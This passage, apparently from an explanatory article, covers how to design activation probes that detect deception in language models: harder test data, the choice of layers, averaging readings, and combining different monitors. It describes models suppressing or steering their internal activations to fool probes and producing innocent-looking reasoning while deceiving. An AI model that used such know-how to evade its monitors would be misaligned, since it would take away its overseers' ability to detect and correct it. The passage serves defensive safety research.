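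OpenAI's safety overview of Astra treats alignment, meaning that the model doesn't try to misbehave, as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. This seems sensible for activation monitors too, because the experiments don't support relying on a probe as the only barrier against a model that tries to deceive its operators.

### Designing better monitors

The most direct improvement is to use training examples that separate the property of interest from whatever usually accompanies it. Jayabahu recommends including both honest and deceptive cases when they are available, and testing a fixed probe alongside retrained ones when conditions change. But if nobody has yet caught a model lying, its operator may have no labelled lies to train on. Examples from other models or from staged deception might help, but they could introduce new spurious correlations.

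Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on data that differed from both the training data and the data they used to choose thresholds. The test data included long documents, conversations with several turns and known jailbreaks. Other developers could make their tests harder in the same way. Examples similar to a probe's training data are a much easier test than the inputs it will receive in use.

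Models have the most control over named concepts in the second half of the network, so Kowalski and colleagues suggest taking readings from layers where control is weaker. But some properties can't be read in early layers. In Jayabahu's experiments, a probe could read a bit stated in the prompt by layer 4 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. When the model had to infer the bit, the probe was still at chance at layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 only around layer 24, just past the middle. The model also has to infer a property like deception, so there may be few layers that contain the information and are early enough for the model to have little control over them.

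Kowalski and colleagues also suggest using kinds of token that a model can't single out and leave unaffected, because models in their experiments had little control over individual kinds of token.

Combining many readings could make weak signals easier to detect. Suppose a suppressed state still raises the average reading by 0.68 standard deviations, which gives 5% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the noise to a quarter, which raises d′ to 2.7 and detection to about 65%. The real gain would be smaller, because readings from one conversation are never fully independent and the drift in the feedback experiments would shift many of them in the same direction. But if the state leaves a small trace at every step, it may be easier to detect over a long task than in a single sentence.

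Using different kinds of monitor together can also help if they fail for different reasons, because one may catch what another misses. A model might produce innocent-looking reasoning while a probe still detects deception, or it might bring the probe's reading back to normal while its actions still reveal the deception. Two probes trained on the same examples offer much less protection, because the same misleading cue could cause errors in both.

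Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to train models against activation monitors or against the benchmark, since this could hide a model's ability to control its activations instead of removing it. Developers can still train the monitors on difficult cases, because that doesn't change the model.
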